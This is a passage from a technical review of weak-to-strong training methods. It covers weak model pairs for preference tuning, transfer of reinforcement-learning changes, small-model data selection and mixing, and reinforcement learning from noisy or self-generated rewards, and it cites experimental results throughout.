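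An error that both teachers make equally cancels out, even if the student makes it too. An error does harm when the student already makes it and the better teacher makes it more than the worse one. Such errors are rare under the theorem's assumption that the teachers are drawn at random. Language models aren't random draws, and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the better teacher may often share more of the student's errors.

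The condition also gets harder to meet as the student improves. For a student that is right 95% of the time, 1 − a² is 0.02, so the same two teachers provide about a fourteenth of the useful signal.

### When a single pair of models is not enough

Two models can differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, and those differences don't cancel out. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset of responses written by many models and ranked by a language model. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, marking the larger model's response as preferred, and repeated this with five different pairs.

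The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points. The last column is for a version with nine models and no judge.

| Student | Original data | Single pairs, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |

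Single pairs produced little or nothing for most students, and the original data did better for all five. Curci and colleagues attribute this to style. If a feature such as bullet points appears at different rates in the two models' responses, a student can tell chosen from rejected by that feature alone:

accuracy from one feature = 1/2 + 1/2 × |rate in larger model − rate in smaller model|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the rates stay the same. When the pairs come from many models, a model that uses bullet points often sometimes writes the rejected response, so bullet points become a less reliable cue.

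The real datasets contained such shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. On school word problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. The students also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with single pairs than with the original data, but their benchmark scores improved less.

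This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't remove the style differences and train again. Instead, they tested whether more variety would help. It did for three of the four students they tried, though the results stayed below those for the original data. For this version, they ranked the nine models by benchmark scores because size is a poor guide to quality across different model families.

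The study is stronger evidence against labelling responses by model size than against the delta learning hypothesis's claim that models can learn from weak data, because many of its teachers were far stronger than its students. On three benchmarks, Gemma2-27B averaged 78.9% and Gemma2-9B 72.8%, while the student Mistral-7B averaged 44.4%. Some early runs also used learning rates that proved too high for single-pair data, which may have exaggerated the worst results. Response length may explain part of the disagreement with the Tülu experiment, where the chosen Qwen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and still did poorly.

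Other results are mixed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports an additional failure case, in which a pair of search models, 7B over 3B, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The developers of the open model Olmo 3, however, found that size-based pairs and judge-ranked pairs complement each other.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that weak pairs also work for mathematical reasoning, but its results make it less clear what the student learns. Nemotron-8B was trained to prefer solutions by s1-7B over solutions by s1-3B, without checking any answers. It improved about as much as when it was trained to prefer right solutions over wrong ones from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

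Lee and colleagues then took all the solutions from one model and varied only which solution in each preference pair had the right answer. The student's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when training preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. A simpler explanation is that preference tuning on such solutions helps a little whichever one is preferred. That can't account for every result, because reversing the pairs lowered scores in Geng and colleagues' experiments, but a run with randomly assigned preferences would help test it.

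### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

The two weak models can be the same model before and after training, rather than models of different sizes. The difference between them is then whatever the training changed. Geng and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues with an early version from 2024, which used the change in a 1.5B model's behaviour during preference tuning to tune a 7B model. An older approach, task arithmetic, reuses the difference between two models' weights instead of their behaviour.

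Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct-OPD, relies on the reweighting formula that Li and Liu use to describe elicitation, in which training multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward / β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward / β = log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

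So comparing the two versions of a small model gives an estimate of the reward that trained it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) notes that the estimate is exact only if training reached an idealised optimum.

The student writes its own responses. At each token, the two small models calculate how likely they would be to write each of the student's most probable next tokens. The reward for a token is the log of its probability after reinforcement learning minus the log of its probability before. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. Ideally, the result is

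new student probability ∝ old student probability × (small model after / small model before)^(1/α)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a small model's chance of checking its work from 2% to 6%, and the student already does so 20% of the time. With α at 1, the student's chance rises to about 44%. Imitating the small model would instead pull it down towards 6%.

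Feng and colleagues used a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had raised from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME. These are the students' scores, averaged over repeated attempts:

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

Two of the three students started above the trained teacher, so they test whether a weaker model can help a stronger one. The third, Qwen3-1.7B, started below the teacher, so its ten-point gain, the best-known result, does not test this. When R1-Distill-7B imitated the teacher directly, its score on the 2024 test fell to about 50%.

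The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 chips, not counting the small model's own training. For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained both a 1.5B and a 7B model for 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning. The small model took 160 hours on 32 chips and the large one took about 320 hours. Training the small model and transferring the change used roughly half as much compute as training the 7B model directly, and gave the 7B model a higher score. A developer could save more compute by reusing one small model's training for several students. Direct-OPD reduces the compute needed for verified training, but the small model still needs problems with checkable answers.

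The reward becomes unreliable when the student writes something neither small model would. A token gets the same reward whether its probability rises from 2% to 6% or from two in a billion to six in a billion, though the second change may be noise. Longer responses seem to make this worse. After 40 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8% when it trained on responses of up to 2,000 tokens and 45.6% when the limit was 6,000. The best penalty also varied between pairs of models, and a higher reward did not reliably mean better answers.

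As a remedy, *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) keeps only the rewards at the 10% of positions in each response where the two small models' predictions differ most. This beat the original method in seven of eight settings and tied it in the eighth. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the same idea to other pairs, including a larger and a smaller base model, or a single model run once with correct hints and once with wrong ones.

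## Can small models choose training data for large ones?

The weak models described so far supplied the labels, worked solutions, or comparisons between two responses that the student learned from. A small model can also help by choosing which existing examples a larger model should train on. Because the answers come from elsewhere, the small model can do this without being able to produce them, as long as it ranks the examples roughly as the large model would.

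Choosing training data is much easier than labelling it. A small model that can't solve olympiad problems may still rank them as harder than primary-school problems, because it predicts their solutions less accurately. A large model may predict both better but rank them in the same order. Mistakes in choosing also do less harm, since a badly chosen example with a correct answer mostly wastes training time, while a wrong label teaches the large model something false. The serious risk is that the small model consistently leaves out a kind of example the large model needs.

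Many selection methods use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | everything before it))

A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. A model that gives each token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens every time.

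### Choosing instructions with GPT-2

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, to choose finetuning data for LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion. Each training example pairs an instruction with a response. GPT-2 calculates the perplexity of the response with and without the instruction in front of it, and the ratio is the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

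IFD = perplexity of response given the instruction / perplexity of response alone

Suppose an instruction is to rewrite a given sentence in the past tense. The response might have a perplexity of 40 by itself but only 8 after the instruction, which already contains most of the words, so its IFD score is 0.2. The instruction "Write a story about a lighthouse" reveals much less of the response. If it lowers the perplexity from 25 to 20, the score is 0.8.

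Superfiltering would choose the second example, because a high score suggests that the instruction is hard for the model to follow. It keeps the highest-scoring examples among those below 1. A score above 1 means the instruction makes the response harder to predict, so the two may not belong together. GPT-2 needs no extra training to compute these scores.

The method assumes that GPT-2 ranks examples much as a larger model does. Li and colleagues checked this against LLaMA2-7B on three datasets, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

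| Dataset | Rank correlation of IFD scores | Shared examples in top 5% | Shared examples in top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

Two random selections of 5% would share about 5% of their examples, so the models' selections overlap far more than they would by chance. But a filter only uses the top of the ranking, where most of the examples GPT-2 selects differ from LLaMA2-7B's.

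Agreement between models also isn't enough to make a score useful. On Alpaca, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B agree slightly more about plain perplexity (0.73) than about IFD, but perplexity turned out to be a terrible way to choose examples. Li and colleagues finetuned LLaMA2-7B on 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and GPT-4 compared its responses with those of a copy finetuned on the whole dataset. The result is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so 1 is a draw:

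| How the 5% were chosen | Score against full data |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B's IFD scores | 1.30 |
| GPT-2's IFD scores | 1.13 |
| At random | 0.94 |
| GPT-2's perplexity | 0.26 |

With 218 test instructions, 1.13 means 29 more wins than losses. Random selection had only 14 more losses than wins, so most of Alpaca was unnecessary no matter which model chose the data. Three human judges also favoured the model trained on GPT-2's selection, by 50 instructions to 32, with 18 ties. On Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses GPT-4 wrote, the result was 49 to 46, nearly a draw.

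Training on the selected 5% of Alpaca raised the average over four benchmarks from 55.3 to 55.7 for the 7B model and from 58.8 to 61.0 for the 13B model. But the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 47.0 to 45.2.

The main advantage of using a small model is speed. GPT-2 took 8 minutes to filter the data and LLaMA2-7B took 161. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on each selection, LLaMA2-7B's selection was better at all three sizes they tried (5, 10 and 15% of the data). GPT-2's selection is therefore a fast approximation of the large model's. Saving two and a half hours matters little for 52,000 examples, but the same speedup would matter for a dataset a thousand times larger.

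The scores also favour certain tasks. On Alpaca, the top 5% of examples includes many requests for stories and essays, while the bottom 5% includes many requests to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence. LLaMA2-7B's scores show the same pattern, so a larger selector wouldn't remove it. A developer who wants a model to edit text should test editing separately before trusting an average score.

### Pruning pretraining text

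Selection could save much more in pretraining, where there is far more text. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a random part of a text collection and used the model to calculate the perplexity of every remaining document. They then selected half of those documents by perplexity and trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on them.

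The best half to keep depended on the collection. For the Pile, which is mostly curated sources such as scientific papers and code, the half with the highest perplexity worked best. For Dolma, which is mostly web pages, the middle half by perplexity worked best. Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts the right choice, and the best rule for one collection can make a model worse on another. But the rule that worked best for the 1B model also worked for the 3B model, so a developer could look for it at the smaller size.

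The scores below are averages over 33 question-answering tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how much sooner the model trained on selected text reached the other model's final score.

| Collection and model | All text | Selected half | Training steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1B | 13.7 | 15.6 | 24% |
| Pile, 3B | 18.6 | 20.7 | 31% |
| Dolma, 1B | 13.8 | 15.4 | 22% |
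| Dolma, 3B | 19.2 | 19.8 | 12% |

By a rough calculation, training the small model and scoring the text takes about 5% as much compute as a 3B run, but about 25% as much as a 1B run. The method therefore saves compute for the 3B models, while for the 1B models the extra compute roughly cancels the saving. But the gain on Dolma was smaller for the larger model, and for the 1B model it fell from 1.5 to 0.8 points when training used five times as much text. Developers now usually train on far more text than the standard amount in this experiment, so their gains would probably be smaller than those in the table.

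Although the averages hide it, scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons. The drop was clearest for the 3B model trained on the Pile, from 4.9 to 2.9. These scores are all close to guessing, so they are weak evidence, but one would expect removing code and science to cause such a loss. Pruning the Pile cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and PubMed Central articles by at least a factor of three, while the share of web text nearly doubled.

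Perplexity doesn't separate difficult text from useless text. An unfamiliar proof and a string of random characters both have high perplexity for a small model, while clean code and repetitive boilerplate may both have low perplexity. A perplexity filter that removes the useless text in either case can easily remove the useful text too.

A larger model should choose text better, since it can predict more of the proof but still can't predict random characters. *When Less is More* (2023) found that choosing text with a 52-billion-parameter model improved the final model's perplexity by 2.2% over the best result with a 124-million-parameter one. But this doesn't show how much a larger selector would help on benchmarks, because perplexity can mislead here too. In the experiments by Ankner and colleagues, the 1B models trained on selected text had worse perplexity on the original collections but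 still did better on the tasks.

### Choosing examples that differ from each other

Researchers can also use a small model to find redundant examples without ranking their quality. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, finetuned Pythia-70M on a set of mathematics problems and recorded its loss on each example at several points in training. They grouped examples whose losses rose and fell in similar ways into 100 clusters, then took roughly equal numbers from each.

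The idea is that examples with similar loss histories push the model's weights in similar directions, so a few of them can represent the rest. Sampling equally from each cluster also protects rare kinds of problem. Suppose three clusters contain 40, 1,000 and 9,000 examples, and the budget is 300. S2L takes all 40 from the smallest cluster and 130 from each of the others, which raises the rare kind of problem from 0.4% of the full data to 13% of the selected data.

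The theory behind S2L assumes that an example's loss history is similar in the small and large models. The researchers found that examples clustered together using Pythia-70M also had similar loss histories to one another in Pythia-2.8B, even where those histories differed from the ones in the smaller model.

The best-known result is that 30,000 examples, 11% of the dataset, were enough for Pythia-410M to beat a copy finetuned on all 262,040. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, gives a clearer picture of what the selection added. These are its average scores over six mathematics tests:

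| Finetuning data for Phi-2 | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 50,000 random examples | 54.1% |
| 50,000 examples chosen by S2L | 57.3% |
| All 262,040 examples | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement came from finetuning on any mathematics problems at all, and choosing the problems with S2L added about three points. This is still a good result for a selection method, because none of the other methods in the study beat random choice with Pythia-410M and a budget of 30,000 examples.

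Pythia-410M and Phi-2 trained for as many steps on the selected data as on the full data, so selection reduced the number of examples but not the amount of training. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues halved both the data and the training time. Phi-3-mini did as well as it had with the full data (65.4% against 65.2%), but Llama-2-7B fell from 50.4% to 48.2%, mainly because of a large drop on one test.

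### Setting the mixture of sources

A developer can use small models to decide how much of the training text should come from each source, instead of choosing individual documents. *DoReMi* (2023) first trains a small reference model. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, and increases the weight of the sources on which the proxy's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The large model trains on the resulting mixture.

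In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the proxy model from 70 million to 280 million parameters improved the large model's accuracy, but increasing it to 1 billion brought no further improvement. The paper recommends a proxy of 280 million parameters. When the proxy and the main model were the same size, the proxy usually performed worse, but the data mixture it produced still helped the main model.

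Many later methods train a "swarm" of small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best prediction. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied how to do this while building the open model Olmo 3. They found that the number of small models must grow in proportion to the number of sources, and settled on 3 × (sources + 1), or 75 models for 24 sources. If each has 30 million parameters and trains on 100 tokens per parameter, the swarm takes about 7% as much compute as one 1B model trained at the same ratio. In a test with 64 sources, a 1B model trained on the best mixture matched one trained on the sources' natural proportions in about a third of the training steps.

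Studies differ on how small the proxies can be. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of small and 1B models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the two sizes was above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million, the size that RegMix, an earlier swarm method, recommends. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports more favourable results for tiny models. It fitted a simple additive formula to 512 models with 1 million parameters each and recovered most of the ordering of mixtures at 60 million and 1 billion parameters. The results may be compatible, because fitting a formula to hundreds of runs can average out noise that distorts comparisons between individual runs.

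The best data mixture changes with model size, so even a perfect ranking of mixtures at small scale can lead a developer to choose the wrong one for a large model. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model beat the one best for a 200-million-parameter model, although both calculations used only small runs. Developers should therefore work out how the best mixture shifts as models grow, instead of copying the mixture that works best for a small model.

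Small runs can also fail to reveal data shortages. Suppose a source holds 1 billion tokens and the chosen mixture takes 20% of its text from it. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens uses 0.6 billion from this source and never repeats a document. A large model trained on 100 billion needs 20 billion, so it trains on each document 20 times. Chen and colleagues note earlier work in which up to four repetitions did almost no harm but more than four did harm, and they limit repetition when calculating the mixture.

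### When small-scale rankings hold

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive public test, *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to check whether the collection that looked better at a small size also produced the better 1B model. Ranking the collections by the results of 150-million-parameter models identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs ranked wrongly. Some of these probably involve collections that hardly differ, since repeated 1B runs on the same collection could vary by up to two percentage points.

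The reliability of these predictions depended heavily on the test. Results on easy science questions could be predicted with very little compute, while results on some commonsense tests were hard to predict at any model size. On coding tests, the small models almost never wrote a correct program, so counting successes gave poor predictions. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, they could predict the better collection about 80% of the time. The same method didn't work for mathematics, where predictions of accuracy stayed close to chance.

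That gap matters because developers most want models to improve at reasoning. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) treats it as the measurement problem of finding a score on which a 1B model's improvements track the accuracy of a larger model, such as a 32B one. For plain prediction loss, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model across different training data, with 1/175 of the compute. How closely they tracked depended on the test text and the size of the small model.

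Rankings can also flip because one collection leads at small model sizes and another overtakes it at larger ones. Predicting this takes results from more than one size. Fitting a trend across several sizes could work in principle, but none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried was better than ranking models of one size for the same compute.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that dataset rankings can flip even when the model's size stays the same. They trained GPT-2 on a web collection and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. The original gave better results at one common learning rate (the size of each training step), and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Small experiments usually apply the same settings to every dataset to keep the comparison fair, but the team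 training the large model tunes its settings to the chosen data. A small experiment can therefore lead the team to reject a dataset that would have been better after tuning.

A single training step shows how this happens. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on a validation set is approximately

change in loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η² / 2) × curvature

Alignment measures how far the training data push the model in the direction that helps on the validation set. Curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 5 and a curvature of 100, while B has 4 and 20. With η at 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.045, compared with 0.039 for B. Raising η to 0.04 reverses the ranking, with A lowering the loss by 0.12 and B by 0.144.

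Training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual fixes this by making the second term negligible. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger model separately for each one. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. They also prove that the ranking is preserved for a simple kind of model if it is wide enough.

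At a very low learning rate, however, the small model mostly measures how closely the training data resemble the validation set, rather than their general quality. The developer decides what counts as good data by choosing that set. If the set is poorly chosen, the small model will reliably rank data by the wrong standard.

Wang and colleagues also criticise DataDecide for using fixed training settings, which could make its conclusions specific to those settings. Both studies stop at 1 billion parameters, so neither settles what happens at the scale of leading models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone can't show that their results carry over to larger ones. Checking this requires training larger models, which a laboratory can do for a few datasets. The best use of small models is therefore probably to narrow hundreds of candidate datasets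 down to a handful.

### Weak selectors and cheap copies of strong ones

A small selector isn't always a weak supervisor. GPT-2 is one when it computes IFD scores, because those scores come entirely from its own predictions. But a small classifier trained on a large model's ratings applies the large model's judgement with less compute. Suppose a large model rates 100,000 documents and a small classifier trained on those ratings scores 100 million. The selection then follows the large model's standards, even though the large model rates only one document for every thousand the classifier scores.

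Li and colleagues describe an example of this second kind, in which ChatGPT tagged instructions and other researchers trained smaller models to produce the same tags. Several collections in DataDecide were filtered with quality classifiers, as was the training data for some released models. In each case, it matters where the classifier's training labels came from. If a stronger model supplied them, the result is evidence that strong supervision can be made less expensive, but it doesn't show whether a weak model can guide a strong one.

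Even Superfiltering depends on strong models to write its training responses. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote those in Alpaca, and GPT-4 wrote those in Alpaca-GPT4. GPT-2 chooses which responses the student sees, but the student still learns to imitate text from far more capable models. So the experiment supports the claim that a weak model can select data written by strong models, which is a much smaller claim than that a weak model can supervise a strong one.

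### Where these methods came from

Most of this work shows no visible influence from safety research. DoReMi appeared in May 2023 and *When Less is More* that September, before Burns and colleagues published their experiments in December. As early as 2010, researchers filtered text by its perplexity under simple word-counting models, although they did this to find text resembling a trusted sample rather than to measure difficulty. In 2020, Coleman and colleagues used small models to select training data for larger image classifiers.

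The 2024 papers on perplexity pruning and S2L both cite Coleman and colleagues but not Burns and colleagues. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) traces proxy methods from DoReMi through S2L and RegMix to several 2026 successors, and it doesn't include weak-to-strong research in that lineage either.

Superfiltering is the exception, since its subtitle includes "weak-to-strong" and it cites the 2023 experiments as similar in spirit. The safety research may have influenced how Li and colleagues presented the idea, but the method had other sources. Its scoring formula comes from the group's own earlier work in 2023, and the paper credits Coleman and colleagues with first studying small models as data selectors.

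## How far can a model improve on noisy, scarce or self-made rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires checking a model's answers against correct ones, but developers often have only a few checked problems, an answer key with many mistakes, or no key at all. Without a key, a model can supply its own reward, most simply by rewarding the answer it gives most often. In these cases, the weak supervision comes from a poor reward rather than a weaker model.

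### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied reinforcement learning to test questions without using the answers. (The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning.) Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program finds the most common final answer, which becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
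4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. The model gives it in 40% of attempts and spreads its errors over many other numbers, so 12 wins the vote. With β set to 1, Li and Liu's reweighting formula multiplies the odds of 12 by about 2.7 each round, which raises its share from 40% to 64% after one round and 83% after two.

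Now suppose the model often forgets to halve its result, so it answers 24 in 50% of attempts and 12 in 30%. 24 wins the vote. After two rounds, the share of 24 has grown to 88% and the share of 12 has fallen to 7%. The average reward rises in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes verifying answers with outside tools before accepting a consensus.

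Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by sampling too few answers from those caused by the model favouring a wrong answer. A larger vote removes only the sampling errors, just as averaging a teacher's labels removes only its random mistakes.

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless report large gains (all scores are percentages):

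| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as when it trained on the same questions with their correct answers. It also beat the original model's majority vote, which is possible because each round takes a new vote and the votes improve as the model does. Its scores also rose on tests it had not trained on.

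Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level, so many of its failures had a cause other than difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, those answers averaged 624 tokens and the model solved 71.2% of the easiest problems. The gain was 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

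On AIME 2024, the vote at first picked the correct answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the vote picks a wrong answer, solutions with any other wrong answer still correctly get a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose 10 of 64 solutions share the winning wrong answer, 3 are correct and 51 have other wrong answers. Then 51 of the 64 rewards, or 80%, are correct. But reinforcement learning acts on the differences between rewards, so here it makes only the 10 solutions with the winning wrong answer more likely. The improvement therefore more likely comes from the problems where the vote was right.

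### Comparing three kinds of weak reward

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested weak rewards on questions separate from the training set. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion on mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles, in three settings:

- Scarce data: as few as 8 questions with correct answers, and at most 2,048.
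- Noisy rewards: usually 2,048 questions, with the correct answer to some of them replaced by the model's own most common wrong answer.
- Self-made rewards: either a majority vote among 16 attempts or "self-certainty", which rewards the model for confidence in its own text.

The researchers kept only questions that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. This filtering requires known answers, so even the self-made rewards relied on some outside supervision.

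They then looked at when the training reward saturated, meaning the first step at which it reached 99% of its maximum. With only eight training questions, the results included:

| Training subject and model | Steps to saturation | Test | Gain by then (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH-500 | 10.8 |
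| Science, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard | 14.5 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard | 6.4 |
| Science, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard | 1.8 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Largest Island | 19.8 |
| Puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Largest Island | 1.8 |

Test scores mostly rose while the training reward was still rising, and improved little once it had saturated. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models whose reward saturates slowly are learning methods they can use elsewhere, while those whose reward saturates quickly are memorising answers. For Qwen on mathematics and science, training on 2,048 questions was hardly better than training on eight. Llama needed at least 512 to generalize meaningfully.

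The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated after 170 steps on mathematics but gained more on MATH-500 than the specialised model that took 302 steps. On Quantum Lock, the other puzzle test, Llama gained about 10 points in 29 steps, while Qwen gained about 8 in 150. Time to saturation is a useful warning sign, but a developer still needs a separate test to know whether a model has learned anything.

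With up to 30% of the answers in the training key wrong, most models did about as well as with a fully correct key. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, Llama got worse on both subjects and Qwen got worse on puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost identically at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorising wrong answers as easily as right ones.

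One reason for the tolerance may be that a question labelled with a wrong answer often has no effect on training. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same question, and the question affects training only if those rewards differ. If the model gives that wrong answer in 5% of attempts, all eight attempts miss it 66% of the time and get the same reward, so the question has no effect in that round.

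Self-made rewards failed much more often. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one example, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, and it received full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

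These results seem to conflict with those of Zuo and colleagues, who used majority vote to raise Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, whereas the same model got worse at mathematics in the later study. But Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test questions and took 64 votes per question instead of 16. They also set the length of training separately for each test and report that unsuitable settings can make training fail. A developer without correct answers to check against would struggle to choose those settings or notice that training had failed.

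### What a model needs beforehand

Rahman and colleagues link fast saturation on mathematics to low reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the written steps often don't logically support the final answer. They used a language model to judge the solutions, and it rated many of Llama's correct answers as unsupported by the steps before them. A lack of variety in the model's attempts doesn't explain the saturation, because Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's.

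The paper claims more than its evidence supports when it presents faithfulness as the property that predicts success before reinforcement learning begins. All the models scored high on faithfulness in science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same in puzzles. Only a combined measure, the variety among faithful solutions, identified the most successful model in all three subjects. The researchers also tracked these measures during training, and they measured variety on only eight questions at a time, so they have not yet shown that a developer could use the measures to forecast a new model's results.

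Their attempt to repair Llama is better evidence of what matters. They further pretrained some copies of the 3B base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then finetuned copies on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. They trained each version in three separate settings: with only eight questions, with 70% of the answers wrong, and with rewards based on majority vote.

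The version with both extra pretraining and reasoning traces did best in all three settings. With traces but no extra pretraining, the model improved modestly from eight questions and from majority voting, but not from noisy answers. Final solutions helped only with noisy answers, and only after the extra pretraining. Llama's standard instruction-tuned version either did not improve or got worse in every setting. The traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation.

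Traces contain about four times as much text as final solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the reasoning. The weak rewards also succeeded only after the model was finetuned on tens of thousands of traces, all checked to end in a correct answer.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper that Rahman and colleagues cite, found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as correct ones. A reward decided by a coin toss is equally likely to go to correct and incorrect solutions, so it carries no information about mathematics. Any gain must come from the model and the training procedure. One possible cause is clipping, a limit on how much a single update can change a token's probability, which can bias training towards some outputs.

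The effect did not carry over reliably to other model families. Rahman and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that techniques that work on one family often fail on others, and describe inconsistent results between Qwen and Llama across several studies. In their own experiments, some Qwen models improved even when almost every answer in the key was wrong, while Llama's training reward rose without much improvement on new questions. A gain from a weak reward on Qwen alone is therefore poor evidence that the reward works, unless the researchers also show that a random reward does worse.

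### Finding labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also takes its labels from the model, but chooses them all together instead of voting on each question. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

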